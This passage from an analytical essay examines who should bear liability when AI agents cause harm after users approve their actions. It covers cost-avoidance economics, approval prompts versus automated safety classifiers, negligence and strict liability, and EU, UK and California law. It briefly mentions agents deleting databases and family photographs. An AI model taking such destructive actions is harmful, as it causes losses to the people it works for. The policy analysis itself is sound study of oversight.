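In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when either side alone could have prevented an accident, the loss should fall on whoever could have done so at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". People could in theory agree on this themselves, but Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that bargaining in advance about every possible accident costs far too much.

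If any expert could see that a command is dangerous, the cheapest cost avoider is probably the developer, who can build one check for all users, while each user would have to study dozens of prompts a day. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that operators can do less to prevent harm as a model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know much more about it than they do, so developers should bear more of the liability.

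The user is the cheapest cost avoider when the danger depends on something only the user knows. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a scalex.dev blog post about a game in which people approve or refuse agents' commands, gives an example. An agent asks to read a settings file called .zshrc. Many programmers keep the secret keys to their online accounts in that file, so reading it would expose the keys. Others keep their keys elsewhere and have less to fear, but the agent can't tell which kind of user it is working for.

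### Why both sides need a reason to take care

Most harm from agents depends on what both the user and the developer do. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that a user could in theory avoid damage by verifying all of an agent's output, but this would remove much of the point of having an agent. A developer can't foresee every situation in which people will use its product.

Let x be what the developer spends on care, y what the user spends, and d(x, y) the expected loss, which falls as either spends more. Society does best when

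x + y + d(x, y)

is as small as possible. Each side should therefore keep spending until its last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm.

Making the developer pay for all the harm leaves the user with no financial reason to read a prompt, while making the user pay for it all removes the developer's financial reason to build a better check. If they split the loss by a fixed percentage, both spend too little on prevention. A developer that always pays 60% gains only 60 cents from preventing a dollar of harm, so it will stop spending when its last dollar prevents about $1.67 of harm. A user who pays the other 40% will stop at $2.50.

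Negligence rules avoid this by basing what people pay on what they did. If the courts set the standard of care correctly, each side will meet it to avoid paying. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models this for roads that human drivers share with automated cars. In the model, each road user's share of a loss depends on how their care compares with a standard the lawmaker chooses, and the rule applies to both human drivers and the carmaker's driving software.

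An approval prompt can make what a developer pays for harm depend on who clicked the button rather than on how much care anyone took. If a court or a contract treats the click as the user's decision, the developer's share falls, even if nobody took more care than before.

### A worked example

The dollar amounts and liability shares in this example are invented, but the catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code. Suppose an agent without safeguards would cause an expected loss of $100,000 a year, with the developer bearing 60% and the user 40%. The developer can add an approval prompt that catches 13.6% of the harm, and its share drops to 10% because the user has approved each harmful action. Alternatively, it can add an automated check that catches 89% of the harm and leaves its share at 60%.

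| Safeguard | Expected loss | Developer pays | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Approval prompt | $86,400 | $8,640 | $77,760 |
| Automated check | $11,000 | $6,600 | $4,400 |

The prompt cuts the developer's cost by $51,360. Only $8,160 of this comes from reducing harm, as the developer's 60% share of the $13,600 that the prompt prevents. The other $43,200 is liability for half of the remaining $86,400, which moves from the developer to the user. The user also saves a little from the reduction in harm, but still pays $37,760 more than with no safeguard.

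The automated check prevents $75,400 more harm than the prompt, but it is worth only $2,040 more to the developer ($8,640 compared with $6,600 for the prompt). If the check costs $10,000 more to build and run, a developer that looks only at its own costs will choose the prompt.

Under the Hand formula, that choice would be negligent, because $10,000 is much less than $75,400. So existing law already addresses the problem, provided that the victim sues and the court compares the prompt with the check. A court that looks only at the log will see that the user approved the action.

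### Changing the assumptions

The result depends most on how far the developer's share falls when a user approves. A drop to 10% may be too large, since the Miami jury in the Benavides case still put 33% of the fault on Tesla, although the driver was supposed to be supervising. The developer's share with the check is 60% in every row of the table except the last.

| Developer's share after an approval | Developer pays with the prompt | Developer pays with the check | Most it would spend on the check beyond the prompt's cost |
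|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8,640 | $6,600 | $2,040 |
| 33% | $28,512 | $6,600 | $21,912 |
| 60% | $51,840 | $6,600 | $45,240 |
| 100% with either safeguard | $86,400 | $11,000 | $75,400 |

In the third row, where an approval transfers nothing, the developer will buy the check at most plausible prices. The most it will pay is still below $75,400, because it bears only part of the loss. Below about 7.6%, which the table leaves out, the developer would prefer the prompt even if the check cost nothing extra.

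A higher catch rate helps the user, but it also makes the prompt more attractive to the developer. Players in the game that scalex.dev describes caught about 67% of threats, though they were probably more alert than someone in the middle of a day's work because the game was about spotting threats. At that rate, the loss falls to $33,000, of which the developer pays $3,300 and the user pays $29,700. The user is now better off than with no safeguard, but the developer has even less reason to buy the check, which would prevent another $22,000 of harm. With these liability shares, the user gains from a prompt only if it catches more than about 56% of the harm.

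Developers also lose customers when their agents do damage. If every dollar of harm costs the developer ten cents in lost business, no matter who pays for the harm, the check is worth $9,580 more to the developer than the prompt, up from $2,040. That increase depends on customers blaming the developer. A headline about a blundering husband also shifts some of the reputational damage from the developer to him.

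The example also assumes that the check can detect the harm. Suppose $20,000 of the original $100,000 loss comes from actions that are wrong only because of something the user knows, such as which photographs matter. If the check prevents 89% of the other $80,000 but none of that $20,000, the remaining loss is $28,800. If the agent also asks an occasional, clearly worded question that prevents 70% of the $20,000, the loss falls to $14,800. Such a prompt is a good precaution, and a user who answers it carelessly can reasonably bear more of the loss.

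Adding an approval prompt to an automated check is harder to justify if the prompt mostly catches what the check already catches. Anthropic's testers would have added only 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate, which in the example prevents another $600 of harm. But if the approval also cuts the developer's share of the cost to 10%, the developer saves $5,560 and the user pays $4,960 more. A company could truthfully advertise two layers of protection while gaining mostly from the prompt, the weaker of the two.

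### What the move to automated checks shows

Developers can reply that they are getting rid of these prompts. Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with auto mode, and said in October 2026 that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. It also stopped charging Claude Code users on most of its subscription plans for the extra computing that auto mode's classifier needs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. A company that valued prompts mainly as protection from liability would be unlikely to give them up, or to publish figures showing how badly they work.

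This is good evidence against the idea that coding agents' approval prompts exist mainly to shift blame. It doesn't show that liability has no influence, because Anthropic had other strong reasons to make the change. Prompts slow people down. At business customers that had adopted auto mode, the people using it produced about 25% more pull requests (code changes ready for review), although keener programmers may have been quicker to switch it on. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely.

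Anthropic may also have had little liability protection to lose. A liability cap like the one in its 2025 consumer terms keeps a developer's share of a $100,000 loss close to zero whether or not the user approved anything. The numerical example therefore fits best where no cap applies, such as when the agent harms a stranger who never agreed to the terms.

A developer can also remove a prompt without accepting the cost when the check that replaces it fails. Anthropic cited safety and speed as reasons for the change, but did not offer to pay for damage from dangerous commands that the classifier lets through. If a user lost a database in auto mode, the developer could blame the user by citing its advice to review high-stakes changes by hand, much as Amazon pointed to Kiro's default prompt after its outage.

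The example shows what a developer would gain from a weak prompt, but it isn't evidence of motive, because a developer with excellent intentions would gain just as much. The incentive is probably stronger for purchases than for coding, because a record of approval is useful in a payment dispute and one extra tap barely slows the customer down. But buyers know best what they want, so a developer may have good reasons to keep asking them. If the developer published how often users catch mistakes when prompted, that would be better evidence of whether the prompts prevent harm than its intentions are.

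### Negligence or strict liability

Lawmakers could try to correct these incentives by changing who pays. A developer pays under a negligence rule only if it failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, wants to keep negligence but change what it requires. Htin argues that the Hand formula breaks down when B is the effort of checking a system that the overseer can't understand. If a hospital buys an AI because it finds tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify its findings at any realistic cost. Judges may then reason backwards from the accident and decide that somebody must have been careless. Htin would replace the vague duty to oversee with more specific ones:

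- Deployers would have to design the overseer's job around what people can actually do. In high-stakes work, this could mean making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and training them on the ways it fails.
- Developers would have to show that their systems are robust and that people can oversee them. After a harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.
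- Both would have to keep watching the system after release. Developers would have to fix faults as they came to light, and deployers would have to report major failures and near misses to a central database.

These duties would help many approvers. An employer that sent prompts faster than anyone could read them would breach the first duty, and the approval log would then be evidence against the employer as well as the employee. The recognised standard is the weak point, because a developer could document every step of a risk-management process and still rely on a prompt that stops one dangerous command in seven. Htin would accept compliance with the standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, so victims would need a way to rebut it by pointing to a cheap precaution the developer left out.

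The developer's own software might supply evidence that the developer knew of a risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts treat developers as knowing about any risk identified in their AI's logs or internal assessments. If a developer's classifier marked a command as dangerous and the software only asked a tired user to confirm it, the developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

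Htin objects that strict liability would burden innovation by making developers pay for remote and unforeseeable risks, that it could stifle open-source development, and that it suits products that stay the same after sale. The worry about open source is reasonable, since someone who gives software away has no revenue from it to cover the losses. The objection about changing products is less convincing, because a developer that pays for all the harm has a strong incentive to keep fixing its system.

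Strict liability is also simpler. Schäfer and Schönenberger note that courts only have to establish the damage, not what reasonable care would have been, so fewer claims should go to trial, though more victims will file them. The liability rule also affects how much of a risky activity people do, a point Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?* credits to a 1980 paper by the economist Steven Shavell. In Schäfer and Schönenberger's example, an activity is worth 100 to the person doing it, proper precautions cost 80, and the remaining expected damage is 30. Under negligence, a person who takes those precautions gains 20, while society as a whole loses 10. Under strict liability, that person would also have to pay for the damage, so they would lose 10 and stop. Similarly, a developer that met all of Htin's duties could still profit from selling agents for jobs where they do more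 harm than good.

But strict liability works well only if victims recover their full losses. If only half of them claim, the developer pays for half the harm and takes too little care, unless courts double the damages. Missing claims matter less under negligence, as long as paying damages still costs more than meeting the standard of care. Strict liability can fail in other ways too. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2020) models roads where nobody drives and finds that ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would leave accident risks about where they would be with no liability. He proposes that damages go to the state instead. His model has no supervising human, so we can learn little from it about approvers.

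In practice, strict liability and negligence are closer than their names suggest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American "strict" product liability has drifted towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings. A victim who claims a design was defective now has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. For an agent that relied on prompts, an automated check could be that alternative. *Acting with AI* (2026) favours examining how the user and the AI worked together, but accepts that pure strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of this is missing. Approvals usually leave a good record of what the user clicked but very little evidence of how carefully they read the prompt.

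Mixed rules seem more promising than either extreme. Herbosch would hold developers of complex agents strictly liable but reduce their liability when the deployer was careless, and would expect more care from deployers with better information. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a similar rule for harm to third parties, such as a customer whose data an agent deletes. Operators and victims pay if they were negligent. If neither was, the manufacturer pays for all the harm, even if the product had no defect.

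In the worked example, a developer facing the whole loss would pay $86,400 with the prompt and $11,000 with the check, so it would be willing to spend up to $75,400 more on the check. That equals the additional harm the check prevents. The user would still have a reason to read carefully, since a careless user has to pay.

However, Guerra and colleagues list ignoring the robot's alerts as an example of an operator's negligence. If courts treated every mistaken approval as an ignored alert, the user would pay the whole loss and the developer nothing, and the developer would again prefer the prompt even if the check were free. The rule can work for approvals only if courts ask what a careful person could have caught from that prompt in the time available. Hand similarly considered what the bargee could have done. The bargee could have reported a leak but could not have made the men from the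 tug listen to him about the ropes.

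## Laws that assign responsibility for automated actions

After harm is done, a court may have to decide what a careful person could have caught. Legislators can settle part of that question in advance, and they have tried two different approaches. Some laws require companies to have a person check an automated system, while others make it easier to hold a company responsible for what the system did.

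### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the provider, which is roughly the Act's word for the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The developer can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which measures to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

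- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

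Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system.

Duties like these would have helped some of the people in earlier sections. The subpostmasters had no authority to refuse a figure, and an engineer who has to answer many prompts at once lacks support. But the wording is vague, and neither article limits how many decisions one person can review in an hour or sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

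The duties fall on companies, not on the overseer. Authorities can fine a company that breaches them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). But the Act gives victims no right to compensation and doesn't stop an employer from disciplining an overseer who missed something.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards, and regulators will presume that a company following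 those standards complies with the Act. The standards could require developers to test how often overseers catch errors, which would be an improvement, or they could let developers comply mostly through paperwork.

### The objection that oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable because an agency can point to the human overseer when someone objects to the algorithm. The agency and its supplier can also blame that person when the algorithm makes a mistake.

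Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which supports Green's first point. Telling overseers about automation bias, as Article 14 more or less requires, probably won't raise that rate much. His second point is harder to test, because nobody knows how many bad systems a government would have rejected if it couldn't promise human review. His proposal suits public agencies better than private companies, which don't normally ask the public before they buy software.

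Part of the difficulty is that lawmakers often don't specify the human's role. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine such roles. The examples in the table apply these roles to approvals.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or adapt to an unusual situation | Refusing to delete a live database |
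| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Shutting down an agent that ignores instructions |
| Justificatory | Make a decision more legitimate by giving reasons | Explaining why a benefit claim failed |
| Dignitary | Respect the people a decision affects | Reading a dismissal case personally |
| Accountability | Give others someone to hold liable or blame | Signing off a payment |
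| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has done something | Appearing in a policy as "the human in the loop" |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Making an agent wait for an answer |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keeping a clerk whose checks are no longer needed |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | Explaining an agent's output to a customer |

Someone who approves an agent's actions by reflex corrects very little, but still slows the agent down and gives others a person to blame. A law that is meant to provide correction but provides only accountability has helped to create a moral crumple zone. Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it makes sense to judge it mainly on correction and resilience.

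There is still a good case for keeping the oversight requirement. An overseer's ability to stop a system is useful even if they are bad at reviewing routine decisions. Overseers may also have information that the system can't have, such as which files matter. Article 26 gives them a way to defend themselves, because an employer that gave them no training or authority has broken the law. Repealing it would remove that defence without preventing employers from blaming them. The better reform would be to keep the duty and require evidence that the oversight works, which is the most useful part of Green's proposal.

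### The UK's immunity for people in self-driving cars

The UK takes the opposite approach for cars. Its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will let the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene. Some of these vehicles must still have a person inside who is able to take control. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself.

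*Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, they commit no offence. The protection can also apply after they take the wheel. If they do so a second before a crash that the car has already made unavoidable, they are guilty only if their driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver.

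In other respects the law treats the user-in-charge as the driver. They can still be prosecuted for being drunk or unlicensed, and the immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or how the car is parked if they choose to leave it there. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment to make the car drive itself where it isn't authorised to. They also commit an offence if they switch the system on when a careful user would see that the car's condition made this dangerous. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

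The car may issue a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take over within a set period. The government must, as far as is reasonably practicable, make sure that:

- anyone who could legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- they have enough time to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives another signal when the time runs out
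- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

A user-in-charge who misses the deadline generally loses the immunity, unless the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with the missed handover. The Act's handover is much better than the one Uber gave Rafaela Vasquez, whose car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. But the Act does not set a minimum number of seconds, so the time users get will depend largely on the detailed rules.

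Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", in practice a company, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle driving safely and legally. The company must be reputable, competent and adequately funded. If the vehicle commits a traffic offence, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for victims, and Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) describes it as already in force. Under that Act, the insurer generally pays first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

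One provision could leave the person in the car exposed, because it requires them to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, usually, that the time to take over had not run out. The company responsible for the car will probably hold the records that would show this. The Act allows the government to make companies share data with public authorities and businesses such as insurers, but the person facing prosecution needs that data at least as much.

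The immunity seems to have protected nobody so far, since the power to authorise vehicles was still not in force on 11 June 2026. The government can't use that power until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and consultation on a draft was due to run until 9 September, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Permits for self-driving taxis and buses became available in May, but much of the rest depends on further regulations. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to put the Act into effect in 2027.

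From 7 January 2027, a related rule will bar companies from using words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market cars that are not officially recognised as able to drive themselves. "Autopilot" is not one of the restricted words, but the Act also makes it an offence to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised car can drive itself, which is close to what the plaintiffs in Florida accused Tesla of doing.

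The Act's immunity depends on a clear distinction between people who have to watch the system and people who don't. Vasquez and George McGee were both supposed to watch, so it would not have covered them. A similar law for AI agents would be of limited help to approvers. Someone who lets an agent run under an automated check resembles a user-in-charge, but someone who approves each action is there to watch. To protect approvers, lawmakers would have to consider whether the person had a realistic chance to catch the mistake, which is much harder to write into a rule than whether the person had to watch.

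### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers software, whose status had long been uncertain. The recitals, or explanatory notes, in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) state that this includes AI systems and cloud-based software, and that the developer counts as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

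A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Three points in the recitals could help people who approve an agent's actions:

- A warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.
- Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as that of a machine operator who loses concentration.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

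If an agent is safe only when users read their fiftieth prompt carefully, its developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen users' inattention. The developer can owe compensation even if nobody deserves blame, which also answers Matthias's worry about machines that learn, at least as far as payment is concerned. But a better product doesn't by itself prove that an older one was defective, so a user couldn't win simply by showing that the developer later replaced its prompts with a more reliable check.

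Victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive contains presumptions that make this easier:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or the victim shows either a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage or an obvious malfunction in ordinary use |
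| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the victim shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A victim can show that proof would be too difficult without explaining how the AI system works. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a developer that gave overseers no way to stop a high-risk system might also face the presumption triggered by breaking a safety rule.

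The effect of an approval depends on who was harmed. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the damage, but a third party's actions do not reduce it. Suppose the Davidovs had lived in the EU and the new rules had applied to Claude Cowork. The lost photographs belonged to Nick Davidov's wife. If she had claimed for them, his approval would have been the act of a third party, so it would not normally have reduced her compensation. If he had claimed for files of his own, a court could have asked whether he was negligent, though a prompt about temporary Office files gave him little reason for suspicion. Neither would have recovered much, because they got the photographs back at no cost.

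The directive also prevents companies from limiting this liability by contract, so the caps in product terms would not apply. But it covers a narrow range of harm:

- Only individuals can claim, not companies.
- They can claim for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work at all.
- A loss that is purely financial doesn't count on its own.

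Alexey Grigorev would probably have received nothing for his website's database, because it was professional data.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An agent released before then remains under the old rules, unless an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product. Each country has to pass its own law, and many were late. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so those in countries that are late may have to rely on older national law for a while.

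The directive is meant to create the same level of protection everywhere, but some differences are likely. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording to define when proof is too difficult, so victims there could more easily benefit from the presumptions.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, on AI liability more generally, which would have helped victims prove that a careless company caused their loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the law's return in October 2026, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kokalari overlooks that the AI Act can lead to a fine for a company with bad oversight but does not compensate the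 people harmed as a result.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

Few defendants seem to have tried this argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of it succeeding. Its main example is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterward. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the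 airline to pay him about $812. AB 316 would rule out only the first of these arguments, so a company could still argue that the user was at fault.

The law leaves defendants several defences, and the law firm Baker Botts calls its ban "narrow but targeted". TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that companies could not present any evidence about how an AI behaved. The California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 316*, records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and can present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which would include the person who approved the action.

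A developer that can't blame its agent has more reason to blame the person who approved the action. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some mock jurors shifted blame towards the user after learning that an AI can't legally bear fault. AB 316 doesn't require jurors to be told this, but it removes the main argument that would lead them to blame the machine.

How much this helps the developer depends partly on who is suing. In California, a victim can generally recover all of their financial losses from any party at fault, but each party owes only its own share of damages for things like pain and distress. A customer who loses money because someone else approved a deletion may therefore be able to collect the full amount from the developer. If the approver sues, the court reduces their damages by their share of the fault.

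Even under AB 316, victims must still prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. Herbosch thinks that American courts can handle such cases with modest changes to existing law. For example, they could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make a company liable even if it had been careful. That could help someone harmed by an agent's strange mistake, but would be less useful if the agent was reasonably well trained and the problem was a badly designed prompt.

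### When an employer answers for an employee

In most legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes while doing their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. English-speaking lawyers call this vicarious liability. It would normally cover an employee who approves an automated agent's actions as part of their work, but it might not cover someone who uses the company's agent for a private project. When the employer is liable, the employee usually is too, but victims tend to pursue the employer because it has more money and insurance.

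An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee did something wrong. An AI agent is not an employee, so the employer isn't vicariously liable for the agent's mistakes. In the earlier example of the deleted database, the customer can probably hold the employer liable for the engineer who carelessly ignored a clear warning. The engineer who was shown an inaccurate description did nothing wrong, so the customer would have to rely on a contract or show that the employer itself was careless, perhaps because it let one click destroy data that had no backup.

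A person's approval of an automated action can help the victim, because the employer must answer for the approver's carelessness. But it also gives the victim a reason to prove that the approver was careless. The employer may pay all the damages while the case centres on the approver's mistake. The approver would then be a moral crumple zone because their reputation suffers, even though they pay nothing.

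Employers who pay damages can sometimes recover the money from the employee who caused the harm. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had reversed into his father, a co-worker, and injured him. The employer's insurers paid the father and then sued the driver in the employer's name. Britain's highest court decided that the driver had to repay the money. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted deliberately.

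Other places protect employees by law. German courts generally make employees pay nothing for slight carelessness at work, part of the loss for ordinary carelessness, and most or all of it for gross carelessness. This scale suits approvals well, since missing a problem in the sixtieth prompt of the day is a smaller failing than ignoring a clear warning. California requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs. These rules limit what an approver must pay, but they offer less protection against losing the job. In almost every American state, an employer can dismiss an employee over a mistaken approval without having to show that the employee was at fault.

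### One payment to the wrong supplier

Suppose a building company has a software agent that pays its bills. The company owes $40,000 to Northfield Timber, but the agent prepares a transfer to Northfield Trading, a different supplier. An employee sees the name and amount and approves the payment, and the bank sends it.

The company still owes Northfield Timber $40,000. The bank will probably refuse to cover the loss, because payment rules generally treat an approved transfer as authorised. The company's best option is to ask Northfield Trading to return the money. Someone who receives a payment by mistake usually has to return it, even if the sender was careless. Exceptions include cases where the sender owed the recipient the money or the recipient has already spent it in good faith.

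Citibank made a much larger mistake of this kind in August 2020. It meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. All three people who approved the transfer had misunderstood the settings in the payment software. Some of the lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a trial court let them keep it in 2021. An appeal court overturned that decision in 2022, so Citibank still had the right to get the money back despite the three approvals.

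If Northfield Trading has gone bankrupt, the building company needs someone else to pay. The table shows how each set of rules would apply if the company operated where those rules are in force.

| Law | Who can be made to pay | What the approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken payments | Northfield Trading, if it has any money | Very little, because a careless sender can usually still recover |
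| Contract with Northfield Timber | The building company, which still owes the debt | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, because it provides no compensation and paying suppliers is probably not a high-risk use | Nothing |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Nobody, because it covers only vehicles | Nothing |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody, because the victim is a company and its loss is purely financial | Nothing |
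| California law, including AB 316 | The developer, if the company has a valid claim and the contract allows it | The developer can't blame the agent's autonomy, but can blame the employee and, through them, the company |
| Employment law | The employee, in limited cases | It identifies the employee, who may face discipline or have to repay part of the loss |

The new European and British laws do not help the building company or its employee. Even in California, American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between businesses that have a contract, so the contract with the developer may matter more than AB 316. If that contract caps what the developer must pay, the company will bear most of the loss and decide for itself how to treat the employee.

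The outcome changes if the money belonged to someone else. If an accountancy firm's agent had made the same mistake with a client's money, the client could demand the money from the firm, which would be liable for its employee's carelessness as well as its own. The employee's approval would then strengthen the client's claim. A private individual whose own agent paid the wrong person would be in a weaker position than the client, because the Product Liability Directive excludes purely financial losses for individuals too.

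The wording of the prompt could matter more than any of these laws. If it showed "Northfield Trading" and the employee had the invoice from Northfield Timber on their desk, the developer would have a good argument that the employee should have noticed. If it showed "Northfield Timber" above Northfield Trading's account number, the employee would have had to check the number against the supplier's records to catch the error. It would then be much harder for the developer to blame the employee, and the company would have a stronger case that the product was at fault. To prove it, the company would need a record of what the employee saw on the screen, not just a log of the click.
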